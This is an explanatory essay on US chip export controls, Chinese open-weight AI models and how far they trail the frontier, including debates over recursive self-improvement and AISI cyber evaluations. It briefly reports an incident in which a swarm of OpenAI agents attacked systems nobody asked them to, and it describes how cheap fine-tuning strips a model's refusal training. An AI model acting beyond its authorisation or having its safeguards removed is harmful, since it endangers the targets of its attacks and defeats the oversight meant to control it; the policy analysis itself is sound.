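# Chip restrictions, open-weight AI and recursive self-improvement: how much delay, and what it is worth

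## Open-weight models, chips and who restricts them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access, so customers can send questions and get answers but don't receive the weights. The frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, is currently closed.

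Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. How long a chip shortage delays open-weight developers, and what that delay is worth to everyone else, depend on what releasing a model's weights does and what developers need chips for.

Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source. An open-source model would come with its training code and a full enough account of its training data for an outsider to rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that fully documented their training data. This matters little for most purposes, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

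### What a release gives up

A developer with a closed model can monitor what customers ask, block some requests, close accounts and withdraw the model, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this his main objection to open release in July 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). In the same article, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, added that users can keep running an old version after the developer has found a serious vulnerability in it. The developer can't recall those copies because it has no way to reach them.

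Some safeguards are part of the weights themselves, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. But someone who has the weights can train the model a little further, on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

Teaching a model knowledge it never acquired is harder than switching off its refusals. Alibaba says it removed data aimed at boosting cyberattack skills from the training data for Qwen4-Max, its newest flagship (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). If Alibaba had released the weights, a downloader who wanted those skills would have had to find suitable material and train the model on it. Anyone with the weights could still have attempted this, for as long as they liked and without being monitored.

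### Who publishes strong models

At the end of 2026, the Chinese developers of strong open-weight models are Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi. The others are Mistral in France, and Meta, OpenAI and the start-up Thinking Machines in the United States. By Mozilla's count, on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores, and open models held the next four.

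A company on this list may still withhold its best models. OpenAI's newest flagships, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major releases between 9 and 18 November, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, none of which has downloadable weights.

Alibaba is a surprising member of the eight because it published the weights of its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November as a paid service only, which Stan presents as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. But according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model whose weights Alibaba had published. If so, the open flagship was a one-generation exception, and Alibaba has returned to selling its largest model and giving away smaller ones. It has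 promised smaller ones again. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) quotes the announcement that open-weight Qwen4 models "will soon be released to developers worldwide", with no sizes, licence or date.

This complicates any measurement of how far open-weight models trail the frontier, because the lag depends on what developers decide to publish as well as what they can build. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the research group's findings, puts the average lag at about four months in early 2026. If Moonshot and Z.ai followed Alibaba's example, the lag would grow even if nobody's access to chips changed.

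### What developers use chips for

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, usually measured in FLOPs, or individual arithmetic operations. Developers use it for training, experiments and inference. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights. Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers test changes in method before using them in a full training run. Over a year, experiments can use more compute in total than the final training run. Inference is running a finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff.

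A frontier training run takes on the order of 10^26 FLOP, and the largest probably take several times that. The figure is rough because the leading developers no longer publish theirs. The H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that rate, ten thousand H200s would need between nine and ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a hundred thousand would need about a month.

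Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Compressed to four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. One H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so two servers with eight chips each can hold the whole model and run it for a small group of users. A government can slow the development of the next model by keeping a developer from assembling tens of thousands of chips, but it can do very little to stop someone from running an existing model on sixteen chips bought or rented in a country where they are sold freely.

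A company that serves millions of people needs many chips for inference alone, so a shortage limits its sales as well as its research.

### Why the restrictions reach open weights at all

American chip controls depend on where a company is headquartered, not on whether it publishes its model weights. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that they cover firms based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, and firms whose ultimate parent is based there. Mistral can buy Nvidia's newest chips and publish any model it trains on them. Alibaba faced the same limits before and after it launched a closed flagship model. The controls affect open-weight AI only because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

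GZERO Media argues that Chinese openness is partly a response to the controls, because firms that had to build cheaply on weaker hardware benefit when developers worldwide improve their models. A developer without enough chips to serve customers worldwide also has a reason to publish its weights, since customers can then run the model on their own chips. Neither argument shows how much of the openness the controls explain, and Alibaba's decision in November suggests that ordinary commercial considerations can outweigh both. But if the arguments are even partly right, tighter chip restrictions could slow Chinese developers while giving them more reason to publish their models.

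### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, began controlling exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with a slower link between chips (400 gigabytes a second instead of 600), and DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In 2023 BIS extended the controls to those chips by using total processing performance and performance density as criteria, and Nvidia followed with the H20, which has fewer cores but fast memory. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with three tiers of countries and a presumption of denial for China. BIS never enforced the rule and did not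 formally rescind it until November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). David Feith writes for the Hudson Institute that the Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. In August BIS approved H20 sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% payment, and on 15 January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In November 2026 BIS extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries (BIS, 2026).

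The step from the H20 to the H200 was large and mattered most for training. Generating text requires reading the weights from memory repeatedly, so the H20's fast memory made it a decent inference chip despite its slow arithmetic. Training needs fast arithmetic, and the H200 does six to seven times as much per second. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that the change of policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This estimate compares individual chips and leaves out how many a buyer can get. Washington also did not change its policy on the newest generations. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) reports that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips and that the administration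 never agreed to sales of Blackwell, the generation in between.

### Beijing's part in the shortage

Few chips reached Chinese data centres after the US permitted sales. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026, an American enforcement official told Congress (*Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The first deliveries came in August. The US allowed each approved company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

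By then the Chinese government was restricting imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, says that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200, so either most of those chip sales are not included in that figure or the count is too high. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and gave no reason.

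So two governments have limited the supply of chips. Attributing all of a Chinese developer's shortage to American law therefore overstates the law's effect, and relaxing the law would not necessarily end the shortage.

### Restricting chips and restricting weights

Governments can also restrict the models themselves. The US Diffusion Rule included a control on the weights of the most advanced closed American models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Such an order works because one company holds the only copies and has to obey.

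In July 2026 the White House reportedly considered putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations with which Americans may not trade certain goods without a licence. GZERO Media reported that more than twenty companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to oppose restrictions on open-weight models. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. A ban would have kept law-abiding American firms from building products on Chinese models. It could not have withdrawn Kimi K3, and would have done little to stop someone who already had the model file from using it for a crime.

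The US government has no authority over what Moonshot or DeepSeek publish, and nobody can take the weights back after publication. Its best opportunity to affect a Chinese open-weight model is therefore while the developer is still building it, which is why the argument depends so much on chips. Restricting them can delay the model, giving others time to prepare for it.

Chip limits may cause less delay than they seem to, because developers can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. This lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of distillation in July 2026, and Moonshot denied it. The value of a delay may also change through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to produce more capable AI systems. If this speeds up progress at the frontier, a four-month lag will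 mean a much larger difference in what the models can do than it does now.

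## Four views on what chip restrictions achieve

Most arguments about chip restrictions take one of four positions. Some people think the restrictions cause a delay that matters. Others think they cause very little delay, because good methods spread and scarcity makes engineers inventive. A third group thinks the restrictions are worth their drawbacks only if AI that improves itself is close. The last group thinks governments should work on released models, or on defences against them, instead of rationing chips.

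The people who hold these positions were mostly writing about rivalry between the United States and China, and several mention open-weight models only in passing. Parts of an argument for staying ahead of the Chinese government need adapting before they apply to a model that anyone can download.

### Restrictions buy time that matters

Dario Amodei and Anthropic have set out this position in three texts, and their reason for wanting a lead has changed each time.

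In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that export controls still matter when AI training becomes more efficient, because developers use the savings to train better models. DeepSeek had come close to American performance at a lower cost, and some people concluded that clever developers could do without many chips and that the controls had failed. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for any given result. A company with $100 million to spend could now get the model it had planned by spending only $50 million. But a smarter model is worth so much that the company still spends the whole $100 million and gets a better one. Everyone who learns the method gets more out of each chip, so the developer with more chips stays ahead.

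He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. He thought smugglers could hide a trade of that size but would struggle to hide one of $10 billion or $100 billion, so well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. Only the US and its allies would then have such systems, at least for a while. He thought they might turn this temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can eventually help build better AI.

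Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. In one, the US government has closed the loopholes in its controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, with the lead growing. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are a few months behind. Anthropic prefers the first partly because democracies would then set the norms for AI. It also thinks a close race is bad for safety, because companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

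The paper also responds to the view that scarcity will make Chinese developers inventive. It argues that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute, so the developer with more chips will also find more of the improvements. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as AI systems do more of the research themselves.

By September, Amodei saw another use for the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies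 in democracies, then seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment.

### How a lead limits a slowdown

On this account, Chinese projects would carry on at full speed if companies in democracies slowed down, and would pull ahead if those companies slowed by more than their lead. Amodei wrote that slowing down "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI who studies AI development in China, opened an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk with that statement.

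Suppose, for example, that American models are twelve months ahead, and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese companies continue as before. After two years, the Americans have made one year's worth of progress and the Chinese have made two, so the lead is gone. The Americans have reached that level twelve months later than they otherwise would have, which gives them twelve extra months for safety work, equal to their original lead. If the lead had been four months, it would have been gone after eight months at half speed, and the Americans would have gained four months for safety work.

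This is why Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, also wants tighter chip controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his essay he asks Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to act against smugglers and the remote use of data centres abroad. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he believes these measures, together with better security at AI companies, could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. The year or two of extra time he hopes for is about as long as the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's better scenario.

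Put as strongly as the three texts allow, the case runs as follows.

1. The most capable AI systems will be dangerous, and making them safe takes time.
2. Developing such systems takes a very large number of advanced chips. Better methods make each chip more useful but don't remove the advantage of having more of them.
3. China can't make enough of these chips itself any time soon, and governments that enforce their controls can stop it from buying, smuggling or renting enough.
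4. Enforced controls therefore lengthen the American lead, and lengthen it further as AI takes over more of the work of AI research.
5. American developers can slow down by up to the length of their lead without being overtaken.
6. So each month that controls add to the lead is a month that developers can spend on safety.

The arithmetic assumes that Chinese companies' speed doesn't depend on what American companies do. But Anthropic's own paper attributes much of China's closeness to distillation from American models. If Chinese companies depend on copying American models, they have less to copy when American companies slow down, so American companies could slow by somewhat more than their lead.

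Anthropic notes that Chinese labs often publish the weights of models with dangerous uses. For open-weight models, the relevant delay is the time from when a closed model first has a dangerous ability to when an open-weight model has it. Defenders can use the closed model during that time. Anthropic's example is Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic says the model helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

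These two uses of a lead compete, though none of the three texts makes this clear. If American companies slow down until Chinese open-weight models have caught up, defenders lose the months in which only they would have had the better model. A twelve-month lead could allow a twelve-month slowdown, a twelve-month head start for defenders, or a mixture of the two that adds up to twelve months.

### How large a lead would be enough?

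Qian's objection starts from a trip to Washington, where several people said that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the US further ahead, making it more comfortable with slowing down. Qian asked them how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies on offer suggested that the answer was "the larger, the better", and Amodei calls in his essay for a lead "as large as possible".

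Unless policymakers decide how large a lead they want, they can't know when to start using it. Qian argues that throughout the past year people in Washington have felt that China was about to catch up, even though evaluations kept showing Chinese models behind. When Chinese models trail, people point to something else China has more of, such as engineers, electricity, data or users. Qian thinks most of these matter little for frontier progress. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but abundant power can't make up for missing chips. On this reading, the belief that China is about to catch up persists mostly because of anxiety, and "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

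Qian agrees that chips hold China back, calling advanced chips and memory the binding constraint on its computing power. So someone can accept premises 2 to 4 above and still doubt the conclusion, because the months gained only help if somebody decides to use them. Kumari reports that President Trump sees the same lead as a reason not to slow down, because he thinks America must not lose its advantage over China.

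In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the lead is supposed to be in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has better robots or has put AI into more of its factories. He thinks the lead that matters is a specific gap in what one side can do to the other, and that Amodei asserts the step from a better model to military domination without showing it. He also worries that a large American lead could bring on the conflict it was meant to deter, because Chinese leaders who expect the advantage to become permanent may act before it does, for instance against Taiwan.

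Chinese critics think Amodei's plan conflicts with itself because it would restrict China's access to chips while eventually seeking its cooperation. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the combination groundless and hostile. Anthropic believes the two are compatible and argues in its May paper that safety talks with China go best when the US is far ahead.

### Restrictions buy little

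Nvidia, which loses sales to the controls, is the best-known proponent of the second view. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies on. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, had argued similarly in January that rules designed to impede China's progress in AI "may actually be accelerating it". The full argument has these steps.

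1. A developer's results depend on its methods as well as its chips, and useful methods soon spread to other companies.
2. A developer that is short of chips has a stronger reason to find methods that need fewer.
3. A country that can't rely on foreign chips has a stronger reason to make its own, and an export ban hands its chipmakers a market without their strongest competitor.
4. Most customers don't need the best model in the world. They need one that does the job at a good price.
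5. So the restrictions cause a short delay or none, while American companies lose revenue and Chinese chipmakers gain it.

Amodei would grant the first premise. His 2025 essay predicts that American and Chinese labs alike would soon adopt DeepSeek's efficiency improvements.

For the second, people usually point to Chinese engineers' work on attention, the part of a language model that works out how each word in a text relates to the others. Attention takes a lot of computation when the text is long. Kumari, drawing on reporting by *Fortune*, describes Chinese labs finding ways to reduce the computation that parts of it need.

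A later Brookings article, *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), supports the third premise. It cites GLM-5, an open model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), as the product of domestic Chinese chips alone. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also fit the premise, since they protect Chinese chipmakers at the expense of Chinese AI developers. Anthropic rejects the premise. It notes that China began its big state chip programmes years before the controls, and cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027.

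On the fourth view, Kumari gives figures from Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI. Several Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models, which kept their advantage on the hardest tasks. That advantage matters less to someone selling software to ordinary businesses than to someone who fears an attack that only a very capable model could plan.

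Chinese state media go further and say the controls have already failed. *China Daily*, the government's English-language newspaper, made this claim in September 2026 and pointed to DeepSeek and Kimi K3 as models that perform well enough for much less money, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Anthropic had already dismissed such claims in a May paper. It wrote that within China they came mainly from officials and state media, probably to influence American policy, and that executives at Chinese labs complained of a chip shortage. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter issue about that paper, accuses the company of holding its beliefs like a religion and refusing to consider evidence against them.

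The two sides interpret DeepSeek's success in 2025 in opposite ways. According to the Brookings commentary from that January, Chinese engineers were making progress by learning to use limited resources more efficiently. Amodei thinks DeepSeek wasn't short of resources. He guesses it had a third to a half as many chips as the major American companies. Its model roughly matched American ones that were seven to ten months older, at a cost he considered normal given how fast training was getting cheaper. If he is right, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of how a developer copes with a severe shortage, because DeepSeek hadn't yet faced one.

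The claim that controls speed China up is harder to defend than the claim that they slow it down too little to be worth the money. The first requires the gains from forced efficiency to exceed everything a developer could have done with the missing chips, even though a company with plenty of chips can look for efficient methods too. The second is enough to justify selling the chips if a few months' delay has little value.

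### Restrictions pay only if self-improving AI is near

The Brookings article of 26 February 2026 is about the value of a few months. It appeared after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China and former Biden administration officials attacked the decision. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts".

The Brookings article takes its central question from Sullivan, who asked with Tal Feldman in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. Brookings defines superintelligence as computer models that substantially surpass humans in all cognitive tasks. Sullivan and Feldman argued that if it is achievable, rivals would find it hard to imitate quickly, and with China racing at full speed, the US should tighten its controls as far as it can enforce them. The Brookings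 article answers instead that AI will level off for a long time.

1. Strict controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place.
2. That price is worth paying if a delay of a few years would let American firms reach superintelligence first, since the advantage would then be permanent.
3. The delay has this value only if superintelligence is close and requires the high-end chips that the controls cover.
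4. AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on some benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs.
5. Without superintelligence in sight, the US does better to loosen the controls.

The article doesn't explain at length why being first by a few years would give a permanent advantage. According to Amodei's 2025 essay, the leader would keep pulling away by using its AI to build better AI. The conditional argument therefore depends on self-improvement, and on whether it starts soon.

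Premise 4 has not held up. Less than two months after the article appeared, Anthropic was distributing Mythos Preview, the model behind Firefox's burst of security fixes. By September, Amodei described progress as drastically faster than before the summer. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its products as powerful, but the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident involved another company's systems. A swarm of agents that mounts cyberattacks of its own accord is hard to reconcile with modest gains and no breakthroughs.

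People may have mistakenly seen a plateau partly because they looked only for gains from larger pre-training runs, while OpenAI and Anthropic were scaling up post-training. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns from an enormous body of text. Post-training includes practice on tasks with feedback. Qian quotes estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of the two companies' combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%.

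The other premises don't depend on premise 4, but without it they no longer support looser controls. They don't necessarily support tighter ones either, because AI can progress quickly without superintelligence being imminent. A reader who accepts the first three premises now has to estimate how close superintelligence is and weigh the risks of error in each direction. Keeping the controls through a long plateau loses sales, but a government can reopen the market later, though Chinese chipmakers may hold it by then. It can't get back chips sold shortly before a breakthrough. The H200 licences limit that risk somewhat by capping exports to China at half of what Nvidia sells to American customers.

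### Chips are the wrong lever

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is more concerned with models already released than with the next model, which is the focus of the views discussed so far. He advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes from the position of countries that neither make advanced chips nor train frontier models. His paper is mainly about restricting access to model weights, but he thinks chip restrictions fail in a similar way.

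1. Capable open-weight models already exist, and no single country can stop people from copying them across borders.
2. Removing a model's safeguards takes almost no compute, so limits on compute don't prevent it.
3. When governments restrict access and offer no supervised alternative, users move to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies, where nobody is watching.
4. Most countries can't train their own models. For them open weights are one of the few ways to get advanced AI without depending on a foreign supplier.
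5. Restrictions on access therefore move the risk out of sight and deepen the dependence of poorer countries. Governments should make open models safer to have around.

The second premise rests on a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's paid service for customising its models, and the method also worked on downloaded weights. Gomes concludes that a ban on open weights would leave much of the problem unsolved, because companies sell the same kind of access to closed models. A defender of restrictions could answer that a company can at least police its own customisation service.

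He supports the fourth premise with a count of public cloud computing regions. Only 39 countries host one, and 30 of those have regions with AI chips. The US has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15%. A hospital or ministry elsewhere can send its data to a foreign company, or download a smaller open model and run it on ordinary servers.

Gomes only partly agrees with people who think chips are the wrong lever, because his own remedy works through chips. He wants chips to record what they run in a form outsiders can verify, which he calls attestation, and he wants to limit how much computing anyone can do on hardware without such records. An international body would oversee the system, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in nuclear matters. He objects to restricting who may have chips, and would instead let them spread and supervise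 how people use them. He acknowledges that the transition would be difficult because chips sold before the change would lack the recording mechanisms. Someone could run a model like Kimi K3, which runs on sixteen chips, outside the scheme with a handful of older servers.

The same conclusion follows if the danger lies in weak defences. Bauschard comes close to this argument when he says that an ability to mount cyberattacks becomes a serious strategic advantage if the other side can't detect, counter or recover from them. He is writing about states, but the reasoning also applies to a criminal with a downloaded model. If software makers have already fixed the flaws that the model could find, it helps the criminal much less. Defensive work also protects against closed models and human experts, and it remains useful after open-weight models have caught up.

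But defences take time to build, and delaying the release of dangerous models is one way to get that time. Chip restrictions are therefore useful even to people who rely mainly on defences, provided that those defences are being built in the meantime and the delay is long enough for defenders to notice.

### Where the views part

The four positions share more than their conclusions suggest, and most of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

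1. How far behind are open-weight models? If the lag is a few months, American companies can slow down by only a few months under Amodei's rule. If it is more than a year, the restrictions have more to protect, and Qian's question about what would be enough becomes pressing.
2. How much of the lag comes from compute? Chinese developers also have less money and smaller staffs than their American rivals, and some of them now keep their best models closed. Chip restrictions can lengthen only the part of the lag that a shortage of chips causes.
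3. Can other routes replace the missing compute? A developer might distil a stronger model, rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones, use Chinese ones or find a cheaper method. Anthropic thinks governments can close the first three and that the other two fall short. People who think restrictions buy little expect enough of the five to stay open.
4. Does self-improvement need chips? If AI researchers depend on large experiments as much as human ones do, the developer with the most chips gains most from them. If they can make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips, a follower with a modest supply might accelerate as well, although a leader that starts first could be out of reach by then.
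5. How dangerous is a capable model once anyone can download it? If it would add little to what a determined attacker can already do, a few months' delay does little to prevent mass deaths, and the case for restrictions falls back on rivalry between states. If it could help someone kill a great many people, even a short delay could be worth a lot, as long as defenders use it.

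## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched o1-preview on several benchmarks. An observer in January 2025 could say that open-weight models had reached the frontier's level of four months earlier, which is the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag from September 2024 is the time open-weight developers would take to reach o1-preview's level. It was the same four months, but nobody could have known that in September 2024.

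People who worry about dangerous models mostly want to know the forward-looking lag, but researchers can measure only the backward-looking one. The two are equal only while everyone keeps the same pace.

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the best open-weight model equals the frontier of 1 September 2026, so the backward-looking lag is four months. If open-weight developers now move as fast as the frontier did during those four months, they will reach January's frontier on 1 May. If they move half as fast, they will need until September, and the forward-looking lag is eight months. In general:

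forward-looking lag = backward-looking lag × (the frontier's pace over the past lag ÷ the open-weight developers' pace from now on)

A sudden jump at the frontier has the same effect. On the day a closed developer releases a much better model, the best open-weight model still matches the same older closed model, so the backward-looking lag doesn't change, but the forward-looking lag immediately gets longer.

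### Four months and eight points

The most widely quoted measurements come from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch estimates the difficulties, slopes and model abilities together, choosing the values that best predict the observed results. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months later, scores 158.

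In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points.

A four-month lag seems inconsistent with an 8-point gap. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace gaining 8 points takes almost seven months.

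Most of the difference comes from a lenient rule for what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the frontier wasn't significantly better. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch resampled them many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open-weight model as plausibly matching an older closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. A model can pass that test even if its best estimate is lower than the closed model's. The 8 points are the average difference between best estimates.

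Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has a best-estimate score of 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, has 153.5. By these estimates, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind the frontier when it came out. But the scores are uncertain by several points. If Kimi K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the samples, Epoch measures the lag from the next closed model that is significantly better, which makes the lag shorter.

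When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. That is consistent with the seven months from the conversion, since Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, and the low end corresponds to six months at the average pace. Open-weight models might plausibly match the frontier of four months ago, and they probably match the frontier of six months ago. The six-month figure seems better for most purposes, though people usually quote four months.

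The choice of index matters even more than the rule. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5, which put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the frontier. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. That index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and agent tasks (many-step work with software tools), both of which Kimi K3 does well. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

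The 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish favored Kimi K3 even more. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cybersecurity or biology.

scaling01 also tried to estimate the forward-looking lag, by extending trend lines to the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Moonshot's trend gets there in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model. The trend for the best Chinese models as a group gets there in March 2027, after 11 months. Both figures are about twice the backward-looking lag, partly because Mythos Preview was such a large jump. They are rough, since Epoch hadn't scored Mythos Preview and scaling01 had to convert its score from Anthropic's own version of the index. The error ranges run from about 7 to 14 months.

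### The lag in hacking ability

Open-weight models could be much further behind the frontier in dangerous abilities than in general ability, or much closer. Hacking is the dangerous ability that has been measured most.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, so it was four months behind. The second was a set of simulated networks in which the model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. One attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. There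 GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. It considers the networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It also warns that the shorter lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

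AISI measures the lag on the day an open-weight model is released, counting from the release of the closed model it matches. The lag is shortest on that day, then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Epoch's average includes those later days.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, which trailed the frontier by six weeks on one general index. According to The Decoder, it did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws), a task that matters for safety.

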